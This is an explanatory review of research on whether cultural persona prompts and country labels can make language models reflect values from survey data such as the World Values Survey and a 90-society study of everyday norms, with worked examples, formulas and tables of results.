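# Whether cultural persona prompts can supply values missing from a language model's training data

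## What a persona prompt adds and what the model must already contain

A cultural persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as a member of some nation, community or demographic group. For example, a developer might write "You are a 45-year-old woman from Zambia" before a question about marriage or work. Developers do this because models tend to answer with Western, and especially American, assumptions when the prompt doesn't specify a culture. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) traces this tendency through several earlier studies. Adding a sentence to a prompt costs almost nothing, while retraining a model is expensive. But such a short sentence supplies little of the answer's content, so most of it has to come from what the model already contains.

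Many researchers judge a model's answers against the World Values Survey (WVS), which records what people in different countries value. Since 1981, social scientists have given a largely common questionnaire to samples of residents in many countries every few years. It asks how important God is in the respondent's life, whether most people can be trusted, and how justifiable divorce is on a scale of one to ten. Researchers can ask a model the same questions, with and without a persona, and measure how far its answers are from the national ones. The survey measures culture only roughly, since a questionnaire that has to work everywhere leaves out most local norms. Its results are also public, so a model's training text may include them.

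### From training text to an answer

In pretraining, developers run very large amounts of text through a model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next word a little better. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) treats pretraining as practice on many tasks at once, with no labels to show which text belongs to which task. The text mostly isn't labelled by author either, so a sentence about a Zambian wedding affects the weights in the same way whether the bride's aunt or a tourist wrote it.

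Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good replies), preference training (adjustment toward the replies that raters prefer) and reasoning training (reward for working through a problem to a correct result). These stages also change the weights and can suppress behaviour the model learned in pretraining.

After that the weights stay fixed, and a user can influence the model only through the prompt, the text it receives at the time of use. In-context learning is a model's use of information or examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released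 in 2020, puts the highest probability on "Polish". The prompt showed that a nationality should come next, but the model had learned Curie's nationality in pretraining.

### Missing, unexpressed, or known from outside

Suppose a model gives an answer about country X that hardly any resident would give. The residents' value may be missing, meaning the training text held too little for the model to learn it. Or it may be unexpressed, meaning the model learned it but doesn't show it by default, perhaps because post-training favours another answer. The model may also have learned a good deal about X, but nearly all of it from outsider descriptions, which are texts about a group by people who don't belong to it. These causes can produce similar wrong answers, so researchers have to infer the cause from what happens when they change the prompt.

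There is decent evidence that models often contain cultural knowledge they don't express. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a performance gap between English questions that name a culture and local-language questions that don't. When the researchers put a random word from the culture before the local-language question, the gap fell sharply across all the models and languages they tried. A random word could hardly supply the answer, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. Naming the culture outright, however, made the answers more stereotypical. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers roughly 80 models and 13 locales, adds that weak command of a local language can also hide a model's knowledge of local facts.

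Outsider descriptions are harder to detect, because the model responds to the persona and sounds informed. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, trace the problem to pretraining. Online text rarely states its author's identity, and text containing a phrase like "a blind person" may well have a sighted author. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, some speaking for their own group and some imitating another, and compared them with answers from four 2023 models given identity prompts. When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, models given that persona produced answers significantly closer to the imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity, four models). Asked about immigration in that persona, GPT-4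 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect varied across groups and disappeared in tasks such as labelling toxic messages, where personas changed little to begin with. These were all American identities, so applying the result to national cultures requires a further inference, but the argument about authorship applies equally to them.

### How much the prompt carries

Persona prompts vary widely in how much information they contain. A country label names a country without describing what people there value, so it can only select from what the model has already learned. A norm description states what a community expects, for instance that a guest should refuse food twice before accepting it. A prompt can also include examples of members' answers, such as real residents' replies to ten survey questions, followed by an eleventh question for the model. Norm descriptions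 and examples both add information, and the effect of each should depend on what the model has already learned.

| What the model has | Country label | Norm description | Examples of members' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing usable (missing value) | Answers hardly move, or move toward some neighbouring or generic group | The stated norm shows up in answers, and topics it leaves out do not improve | Answers follow the examples, with little gain on distant questions |
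| An unexpressed value | Answers move toward members' own, even on topics nobody mentioned | Works, though a label would have done most of the job | A few are enough, and the gain spreads |
| Outsider descriptions only | Answers move a lot, toward what outsiders write | The stated point improves and the rest stays an outsider's picture | Topics near the examples improve, while exaggeration may persist elsewhere |

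Real cases will mix these rows. A model can learn about food from residents' own words and about religion only from travel writing. Naming a country often brings survey answers closer to a national average, but the column for country labels shows why this shift is weak evidence for any one row: either an unexpressed value or a decent set of outsider descriptions could produce it. Questions on topics that the prompt leaves out distinguish the rows better.

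Adding facts to the prompt may also fail to change the perspective a model writes from. Wan and colleagues had five models draft interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries, then used another model to judge whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. The reporter was judged an outsider in 5 to 21 percent of the scripts set in the United States and in 73 to 94 percent of those set in Papua New Guinea. In a preliminary test on ChatGPT, Wan and colleagues added passages about the culture from Wikipedia or Reddit to the prompt, but the bias did not shrink, which suggests that ignorance of the culture was not the cause.

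Written fairness guidelines narrowed the spread between countries by making the reporter an outsider more often, not by making the reporter a local more often in Papua New Guinea. In all five models, the outsider share rose for both the United States (in ChatGPT, from 0 to 49 percent) and Papua New Guinea (from 81 to 100 percent). This is only indirect evidence about personas, because the task assigned the role of a reporter but no nationality.

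### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues offered an account of in-context learning that makes the idea of selection exact. Imagine that each training document comes from some hidden concept, which fixes what kind of text follows what. Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts text well has to work out, from the words so far, which concept it is dealing with, and it does the same with a prompt:

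p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The model's answer is thus an average of the answers each concept would produce, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the concept's prior weight, which reflects how common it was in pretraining, times the likelihood, which is the probability that the concept would produce the prompt. For persona prompts, it helps to think of a concept as a kind of writer.

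Because the prior weight is multiplied, a concept that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains, so no prompt can select it. The proofs behind this account exclude such cases by assumption. Xie and colleagues prove that the model finds the right concept as examples accumulate, assuming that this concept belongs to the family used in pretraining. Wies and colleagues, who extend the proof to a finite number of examples, require every concept to have a minimum prior weight, and remark that otherwise the model could hardly recognise the task.

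For the experiments behind the account, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic documents, about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), from five artificial concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompts. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts that the training data lacked. This failure is a clear illustration of a missing value, but the training data contained only five concepts and meaningless tokens.

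The prompt appears in both factors of the formula, so it can shape the answer directly as well as pick the concept. A model with no concept of a resident of X may still have learned, from many documents, that text after a stated rule tends to follow the rule. A prompt that describes a norm relies on this pattern, so it doesn't require the model to have a concept of the resident. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts if it has learned general operations such as copying and reordering.

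### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the training text has three kinds of writer: a US commentator, a foreign writer on country X, and a resident of X. The prompt first contains only the label "from X", then adds a detail that only a resident would be likely to write, such as a complaint about a particular bus route. The numbers below are made up.

| Writer | Prior weight | Likelihood of the label | Weight after the label | Likelihood of the detail | Weight after the detail |
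|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commentator | 0.90 | 0.01 | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| Foreign writer on X | 0.099 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.001 | 17% |
| Resident of X | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 83% |

Multiplying each prior weight by its likelihood gives 0.009, 0.0495 and 0.0005. Dividing each by their total, 0.059, gives the weights after the label: 15 percent for the American, 84 percent for the foreign writer and 1 percent for the resident. The label makes the American much less likely. But foreign writers and residents mention X equally often in this example, so the odds between them stay at 99 to 1 in favor of the foreign writer. The detail fits the resident 500 times better than the foreign writer, which is enough to reverse those odds.

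Suppose the model is asked whether a guest in X must accept a second helping, and that the US commentator would answer yes 20 percent of the time, the foreign writer 90 percent (every guidebook repeats the custom) and the resident 50 percent (it depends on the host). The weighted average is 27 percent yes with no persona, 79 percent with the label and 57 percent with the detail. Adding the label moves the model from 23 points below the residents to 29 points above them.

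If the training text contained nothing written by residents, the label would still give 79 percent, to the nearest point, so testing only the label would not reveal the difference. Adding the detail would reveal it, because all the weight would go to the foreign writer and the answer would rise to 90 percent. Authentic local detail would therefore make this model's answer more of a caricature.

Evidence can raise a very small prior weight, but not a weight of zero. If residents started at one in a billion, three independent details of the same strength would bring them to about 56 percent after the label. This calculation overstates what prompts with many examples can do, because it treats the resident's 50 percent as known. A model that had seen so little text by residents would have had almost nothing from which to learn what they say about second helpings.

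### How well the account fits real models

The best direct support comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used personas that models rarely adopt by default, such as a psychopath and someone who believes that life has no meaning, and filled the prompt with up to 128 yes-or-no answers in character. The probability of an in-character reply rose slowly at first, then sharply around the halfway mark, and then levelled off. Bayesian updating produces this curve if each further example counts for somewhat less than the last. The predictions of their fitted Bayesian model correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities in held-out data, averaged over five personas. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with two other models of similar size as a check, all small by current standards. Bigelow and colleagues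 also chose behaviour that they expected a capable model to manage, so their result shows how examples bring out something unexpressed but doesn't address whether they can supply missing values.

Models often fail other, stricter tests of Bayesian behaviour. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its earlier guesses give it no new evidence, so its probabilities should stay the same on average. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Drift to Coherence*, using Llama-3.1-8B and multiple-choice questions, and found that the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Falck and colleagues (2024) had earlier found violations on artificial tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues regard the violation in ordinary question answering as largely transient, though they concede that a stable average is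 necessary for coherence but does not prove it.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to the persona problem. A simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to infer the user's preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time from those choices and recommend flights accordingly. Without special training, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one in three. After training on that assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84 percent of the time. To use examples of community members' answers, a model must likewise infer preferences from a few choices. Pretraining helps more with survey answers than with flight data, since people have written a great deal about which opinions go together. Still,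 the result is a reason not to assume that a small model will infer a community's outlook from ten replies.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that newer systems generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their stated beliefs, but performed drastically better when they could reason and run code. One test used procedurally generated worlds of fictional protein classes, so the facts had to come from the prompt. This counts against the view that a prompt can only activate what a model already knows. However, a model that writes out a calculation is applying Bayes' rule explicitly, which differs from the process Xie and colleagues described, and we need not assume that it selects a persona in the same way.

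Researchers still disagree about whether prompts can do more than select from what a model has already learned. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, use "skill recognition" for selecting a function learned in pretraining and "skill learning" for acquiring a new one from the prompt. Skill learning does occur in laboratory experiments. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on linear functions. When the training tasks had little diversity, the networks could handle only new prompts of the kind they had trained on, but above a certain level of diversity they generalised to the entire space of tasks. However, linear functions are very different from moral outlooks, and Mao and colleagues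 warn that most work of this type uses networks with fewer than six layers, trained on a different objective from ordinary next-word prediction. Evidence from full-sized models includes a test in which the prompt supplies a language almost absent from the training data.

A persona prompt with real content usually requires the model to combine a stated norm, a situation that the norm doesn't mention, and a manner of speaking. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler kind of combination. The researchers showed 12 open models examples of two word operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, each marked by an arbitrary symbol, and then asked the models to apply both at once. More examples of the separate operations made performance worse. For Llama-13B, average accuracy dropped by 7.5 percent as the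 number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often matched the query to one operation and carried out only that one. Examples that showed the two operations combined did help.

The tasks were word puzzles and the models are now old, so current systems may well perform better. If the pattern carries over to culture, a developer would do better to show the model a few full answers that apply a norm than to list ten norms and hope the model combines them. Liu and colleagues did not test norms, and their word puzzles, unlike cultural questions, had right answers that anyone could check.

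## Naming a country in the prompt: tests on value surveys

Naming a country in the prompt takes little effort and has other practical advantages. It helps people who have to write in English at work but would rather not sound American, and it can distinguish between countries that share a language, which writing the prompt in Spanish or Arabic can't do. It can also change a model's answers a great deal. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with survey results from 107 countries and territories. By default, the model's answers were furthest from Jordan's. Naming Jordan in the prompt removed about nine tenths of that distance.

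Tao and colleagues first posted their paper in 2023 and published it in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2024, by which time it covered five OpenAI models. Several later studies use its method.

### Placing a model on a map of countries

Social scientists often summarise national values with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which positions each country using ten survey questions. Residents say how happy they are, whether they trust most people, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, whether they have signed a petition, how much God matters in their lives, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. They also say which goals a country should put first and which qualities children should learn. Tao and colleagues took the answers from the 2005 to 2022 data of the WVS and its European counterpart, which together include almost 400,000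 interviews.

To draw the map, they standardised the answers and applied principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation between respondents. They kept the first two sums, PC1 and PC2, and rescaled them to match the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A low x means that people put economic and physical security first ("survival values"), and a high x means that they put more weight on tolerance and participation ("self-expression values"). The y axis runs from traditional to secular. A country's position is the average of its residents' scores. A model's answers go through the same weights, and the distance between model m and country c is the ordinary straight-line one:

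d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

The two axes capture only 39 percent of the variation in the answers, so a model can match a country's position on the map even when its answers are wrong. For instance, if a persona overstates the importance of God and understates national pride, the two errors can cancel out, because higher ratings on either question move the position toward the traditional end of the map.

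The default prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey question. The country prompt began "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", and the rest stayed the same. Because small changes in wording can change an answer, Tao and colleagues asked each question in ten versions, with near-synonyms such as "typical person" and "individual", and averaged the results. (GPT-3 got only one version, since OpenAI withdrew it too early.)

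Without a country in the prompt, all five models gave answers close to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. Naming the country brought every model's answers closer to the survey results on average, and the three newest models improved the most.

| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Distance removed | Countries that moved closer |
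|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71% |

For the remaining 19 to 29 percent of countries, the label made no difference or made the match worse. With GPT-4o, the match worsened most for Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the other three European countries went from less than 0.6 to more than 2.2. These four started so close to the model's default answers that almost any change would have increased the distance, but the increases were large. When GPT-4o answered as a Finn, it was as far from real Finns as it had been from the average country with no label. The model could produce answers close to Finland's average, since it did so by default, but naming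 Finland led it to produce different ones. Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94, so a close starting match can't explain its result, and Taiwan remained a problem for newer models.

### Results on newer models

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, put the map's ten questions to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus for 40 countries. They asked what share of the population would choose each option, repeated each question ten times and averaged the shares. This suits the comparison better than asking for a single answer, which has to be one of the printed options, because a national average usually falls between them.

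The four models were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the survey results when the prompt named no country, and 0.15 to 0.24 units away when it did. Daryani and colleagues scaled their map differently from Tao and colleagues, so only the proportional reductions can be compared between the two studies. Naming the country reduced the distance by 61 to 71 percent, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o in the earlier test. Better models and the better question format probably each account for some of the difference.

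Three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression, so naming the country removed only part of the Western default. Averaged over the models, the error was smallest for Iran, at 0.09 units, and largest for Thailand, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the worst five. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these countries have official languages with a lot of text on the web, so a simple shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the large errors.

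A model's movement around the map seems to come from the country name, and not just from the instruction to play somebody. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, kept the questions and prompt wording of Tao and colleagues but replaced the country with one of 234 occupations. Auditor prompts produced more secular answers and dancer prompts more self-expressive ones, but most answers stayed in the Western part of the map. The comparison is an imperfect control because Eren and colleagues used five open-weight models, none of which Tao and colleagues had tested.

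Another way to prompt for a culture is to write in its language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared this with naming the culture, using ten models, 11 languages and 63 questions from the WVS and a questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Both approaches changed the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to those of real respondents than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. This suggests that the local language didn't give access to residents' views that the English label couldn't reach.

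Under every prompt, the ten models also remained biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They were neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance, regardless of where their developers came from. Better language ability doesn't reliably correct this bias either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, 2025) found that language ability and cultural alignment rose together in Google's Gemma models but not consistently in OpenAI's models or the open OLMo family.

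### Speaking as a resident or predicting one

Researchers have often treated different ways of mentioning a country in a prompt as equivalent. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three. One stated the user's country ("I am from Egypt"), one told the model to answer as someone from that country ("Answer as if you are from Egypt"), and one asked it to predict such a person's answer ("How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"). They put 101 WVS questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country, using each country's survey language. They also tested a version that used the language without naming the country.

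Their score measures how much closer the model's answer gets to the residents' answers:

alignment = d(default answer, residents' answers) − d(new answer, residents' answers)

Both distances run from 0 to 1, and the default is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned. If 80 percent of residents say yes to a question, a model that says no is 0.8 away from them and one that says yes is 0.2 away, so a switch from no to yes scores 0.6. Because each prompt produced only one answer, no model can close the gap completely when residents disagree.

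| Model | Local language only | User from the country | Persona from the country | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three ways of naming the country were almost equally effective. With GPT-5.4, prediction was more than twice as effective as the persona and worked best in all 13 combinations. Gemini scored slightly higher, but it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts.

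One explanation is that these models store information about a country as facts about its people, which a request for a prediction retrieves directly. Another is that post-training has taught them to give a cautious opinion of their own whenever someone asks for one, and that a persona only partly overrides this training. The prompts may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions, because every version told them to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure.

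These gains look small compared with the results on the map. The best prompt removed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's initial gap, while the label removed about two thirds of GPT-5.5's in the test by Daryani and colleagues. The one-version difference between the models is unlikely to explain this. Daryani and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues compared single answers, and errors in separate answers can cancel on a map. Wedgwood and colleagues also asked about many less familiar topics, on which the models did much worse.

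The clearest gains were on religion. Under the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.187 on questions about religion and science, well over twice its overall average. Several models also improved on gender roles, work, and the trade-off between freedom and security. The models still had difficulty with trust in institutions, the fairness of elections, accountability for corruption, and the meaning of democracy, and Qwen's answers on trust and democracy got slightly worse. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

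The countries that gained most differ from the Western default in several well-known ways. Under the prediction prompt, Jordan gained the most with three of the four models, and Egypt, India and China also gained substantially. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little, and Qwen's answers moved away from all three, much as GPT-4o's did for Finland and Switzerland. The models can make large, familiar adjustments but are poor at small ones.

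Training a model for a particular region didn't solve the problem. Jais, a model built for Arabic, averaged −0.022 on the prediction prompt for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the four general models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. Jais is much smaller than the leading general models, so the result is weak evidence about whether Arabic training text itself helps.

### How far the scores depend on the format

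All of this evidence relies on questionnaires designed for people, and a model's answers can change with the format alone. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small open models 143 questions adapted from the WVS, with no personas. He varied whether the model explained its reasoning first, and whether the software always picked the most probable next word or sampled among the likely ones. When a Mistral model reasoned first, its mean squared difference from American respondents was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 without. Germans and Iranians differ by 0.069 on the same measure. A setting that many papers don't report can therefore change the result by more than the difference between two very different countries.

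A model can also have strange response patterns even when its average answers are close to people's. People's answers to different questions are linked. For example, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický checked whether a model's answers were linked in the same way. On this measure, the Mistral set-up with the best averages differed from American respondents by 1.62, while the national populations he compared differed from each other by at most 0.95.

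Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested the map itself on 12 models. They kept the meaning of the prompt and changed its tone from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries are from each other, while one of the small Qwen models hardly moved. For each model and question, they then calculated

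noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 42 percent of cases. Some models also refused to answer the most revealing questions. Llama 3.1-8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion in any of 30 wordings, so it could not be placed on the map, which is calculated from all ten answers.

These problems are serious for ranking models by their distance from a country, but less serious for the claim that country labels work. The signal in the ratio is the difference between models, and none of the prompts named a country. A high ratio therefore means that two models' default answers are hard to tell apart, not that one model's answers as a Jordanian and as a Swede are hard to tell apart. Nguyen and Ahmad themselves found the familiar Western default in all ten models they could place on the map.

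Researchers who use country labels have also responded directly to concerns about prompt wording. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and found that none had a systematic effect, though all ten were neutral in tone. Daryani and colleagues, who asked for shares of the population, cite an earlier test on WVS questions in which the distributions from reworded prompts correlated above 0.96. This suggests that rewording preserves the general shape of the answers, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a small shift in one direction.

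*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) is the most thorough check on format. It tested JEV, a model from September 2026 that returns a probability for each answer option and generates no text. Asseri and Asseri asked it Hofstede's questions as matched Saudi and American personas, in English and Arabic, and formulated the request in eight ways. The difference between the Saudi and American answers pointed in the same general direction as Hofstede's published difference every time. In the main set-up, it covered 87 percent of the published difference in English and 62 percent in Arabic. The test used one unusual model and one pair of countries, so it only partly answers Libovický, but it suggests that format affects the size of a label's effect more than its direction.

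Asseri and Asseri measured differences between personas because a model's scores on Hofstede's indices can't be compared directly with Saudi Arabia's published scores, a point they credit to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté. Each index includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and the country scores were published without their constants. Subtracting one persona's profile from another's cancels the constants.

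### What the label leaves to the model

The words "born in Jordan and living in Jordan" contain no information about God, abortion or petitions, so whatever moved GPT-4o so close to Jordan's survey results must already have been in its weights. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the model already had Jordanian values on these ten questions, but poor evidence that a prompt can supply missing values. It doesn't show where the model learned the Jordanian values.

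The model's answers could come from residents' own writing, from outsiders' descriptions, or from the survey itself, whose results scholars and journalists have discussed for decades. A model trained on text saying that nearly all Jordanians consider God very important could repeat this without having learned anything from a Jordanian, and this would not help it answer questions outside the survey. OpenAI has disclosed little about the training text of its models since GPT-3, so outside researchers can't search it for the survey results and have to rely on indirect evidence.

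Some of the evidence counts against plain recall. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's answers for a country with successive rounds of the survey. On average, the best-fitting round was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt didn't bring the answers closer to it. Six countries had reversed direction over the period, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. A model that could look up a remembered table by country and year would have done far better. However, older results have had more time to spread across the web, so partial recall might also produce a lag of several years. Daryani and colleagues also caution that a model may store information that simply mentioning the year doesn't bring out.

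The uneven results across topics support the same conclusion. The published WVS data cover trust in institutions as well as religion, so a model that had memorised them should do well on both. It might still have learned the few findings that people quote most often, surely including the importance of God. The map's ten questions are among the survey's best known, so they are a weak test.

JEV's error on long-term orientation is more telling. Hofstede's scores put Saudi Arabia 10 points above the United States, but JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones. The Saudi personas rated doing a friend a service as more important and expressed more national pride, and the index counts both against long-term orientation. Working back from the published scores would not be expected to produce this error, but drawing on a general impression of Saudis as loyal and proud might well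 produce it.

A general impression would also explain why Jordan is easy and Britain is hard, and why answers about religion improve more than answers about trust in institutions. Someone who knew China only from foreign news reports might underestimate its people's trust in institutions too. Wedgwood and colleagues similarly conclude that the models retrieve a coarse cultural schema that is useful for direction. That fits outsiders' descriptions better than a large store of residents' own views. But both could be present, and none of these studies traced an answer to its source text. A stricter test would use questions whose national results were published only after the model was trained, or topics that the big surveys leave out, such as everyday norms.

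## Estimating everyday norms in 90 societies

The WVS covers God, abortion and trust, but not everyday norms such as whether someone may eat on a bus or argue in a library. These norms are a harder test for a country label because a model can't rely on well-known survey findings about them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on such norms in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. All four models underestimated how much societies differ, and for many behaviours they were poor at identifying which societies were stricter.

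The human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The survey placed each of 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The behaviours include kissing, flirting, cursing, crying, eating, talking and reading a newspaper, and the situations include a funeral, a job interview, a bus, a park and a party. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate the scenarios were on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 to +2.5. Each person rated a random selection of scenarios, so a society's mean for one scenario is typically based on about 54 ratings.

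The survey results appeared in October 2025, two months after the tested version of GPT-5 was released, so GPT-5 can't have learned them from the published paper. The newer models might have, but their estimates were about as poor as GPT-5's.

### Predicting a society's average rating

Each prompt asked the model to imagine that a number of people from a named society had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating. The model had to reply with only a number, and it answered each prompt five times. It was predicting a society's ratings rather than role-playing as an Ethiopian or a Swede. But the task does test what a country label can retrieve, because only the society's name changes between prompts. The test is also fairly generous, since Wedgwood and colleagues mostly got better answers from prediction than from personas.

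Models do this task very well for the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same prompt with 555 scenarios that 555 Americans had rated. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 97.8 percent of participants.

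This comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while each participant gave a personal rating. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a norm they believe others share. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), compared six models with 320 people who also estimated the average, and the models still did better than most of the people.

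Outside the United States, the results varied much more. On average, GPT-5 beat 55 percent of a society's respondents, but the figure ranged from 5 to 94 percent across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 82 percent, with a range of 17 to 99 percent.

### The size and the pattern of the differences

A model can misjudge the differences between societies in two ways. It can get their size wrong, or it can get the pattern wrong, meaning which societies are stricter and which more permissive. For the size, Eriksson and colleagues calculated a compression ratio for each scenario:

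compression ratio = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of the survey means across societies

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. A ratio below 1 means that the model's estimates differ too little between societies. To compare the pattern across societies, they correlated the model's estimates with the survey means, again for each scenario, and averaged the 150 correlations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship between the estimates and the survey means, and 0 means no linear relationship.

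An invented example with four societies, one scenario and three models shows that one measure can be good while the other is bad.

| Society | Survey mean | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Compression ratio | | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

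Model P ranks the societies perfectly but shrinks the differences between them to a fifth of their size. Model Q gets the spread exactly right, but its estimates can't be used to tell which society is stricter. Model R does badly on both ranking and spread, and it gives the same rating to A and D, the strictest and most permissive societies. The four real models had average scores close to Model R's.

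| Model | Compression ratio | Ratio, noise removed | Correlation across societies | Correlation, noise removed | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The columns with the noise removed correct for the limited number of respondents. Chance differences between small samples make societies look further apart than they are and limit even a perfect model to a correlation of about 0.90. The corrections improve the models' results only a little. Depending on the model, 49 to 66 percent of the scenarios had a correlation below 0.30. The models put societies too close together in 83 to 93 percent of scenarios, but the exaggerated national differences that other researchers report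 could still occur in the rest.

The last column gives the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey across the 150 scenarios within one society. These correlations are high, but they are weak evidence of cultural knowledge. People nearly everywhere disapprove of kissing in a job interview and accept talking at a party, and Eriksson and colleagues (2025) concluded that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. A model that gave every society the world average would do well in this column. Scoring each country separately, as many benchmarks do, would have hidden the problem.

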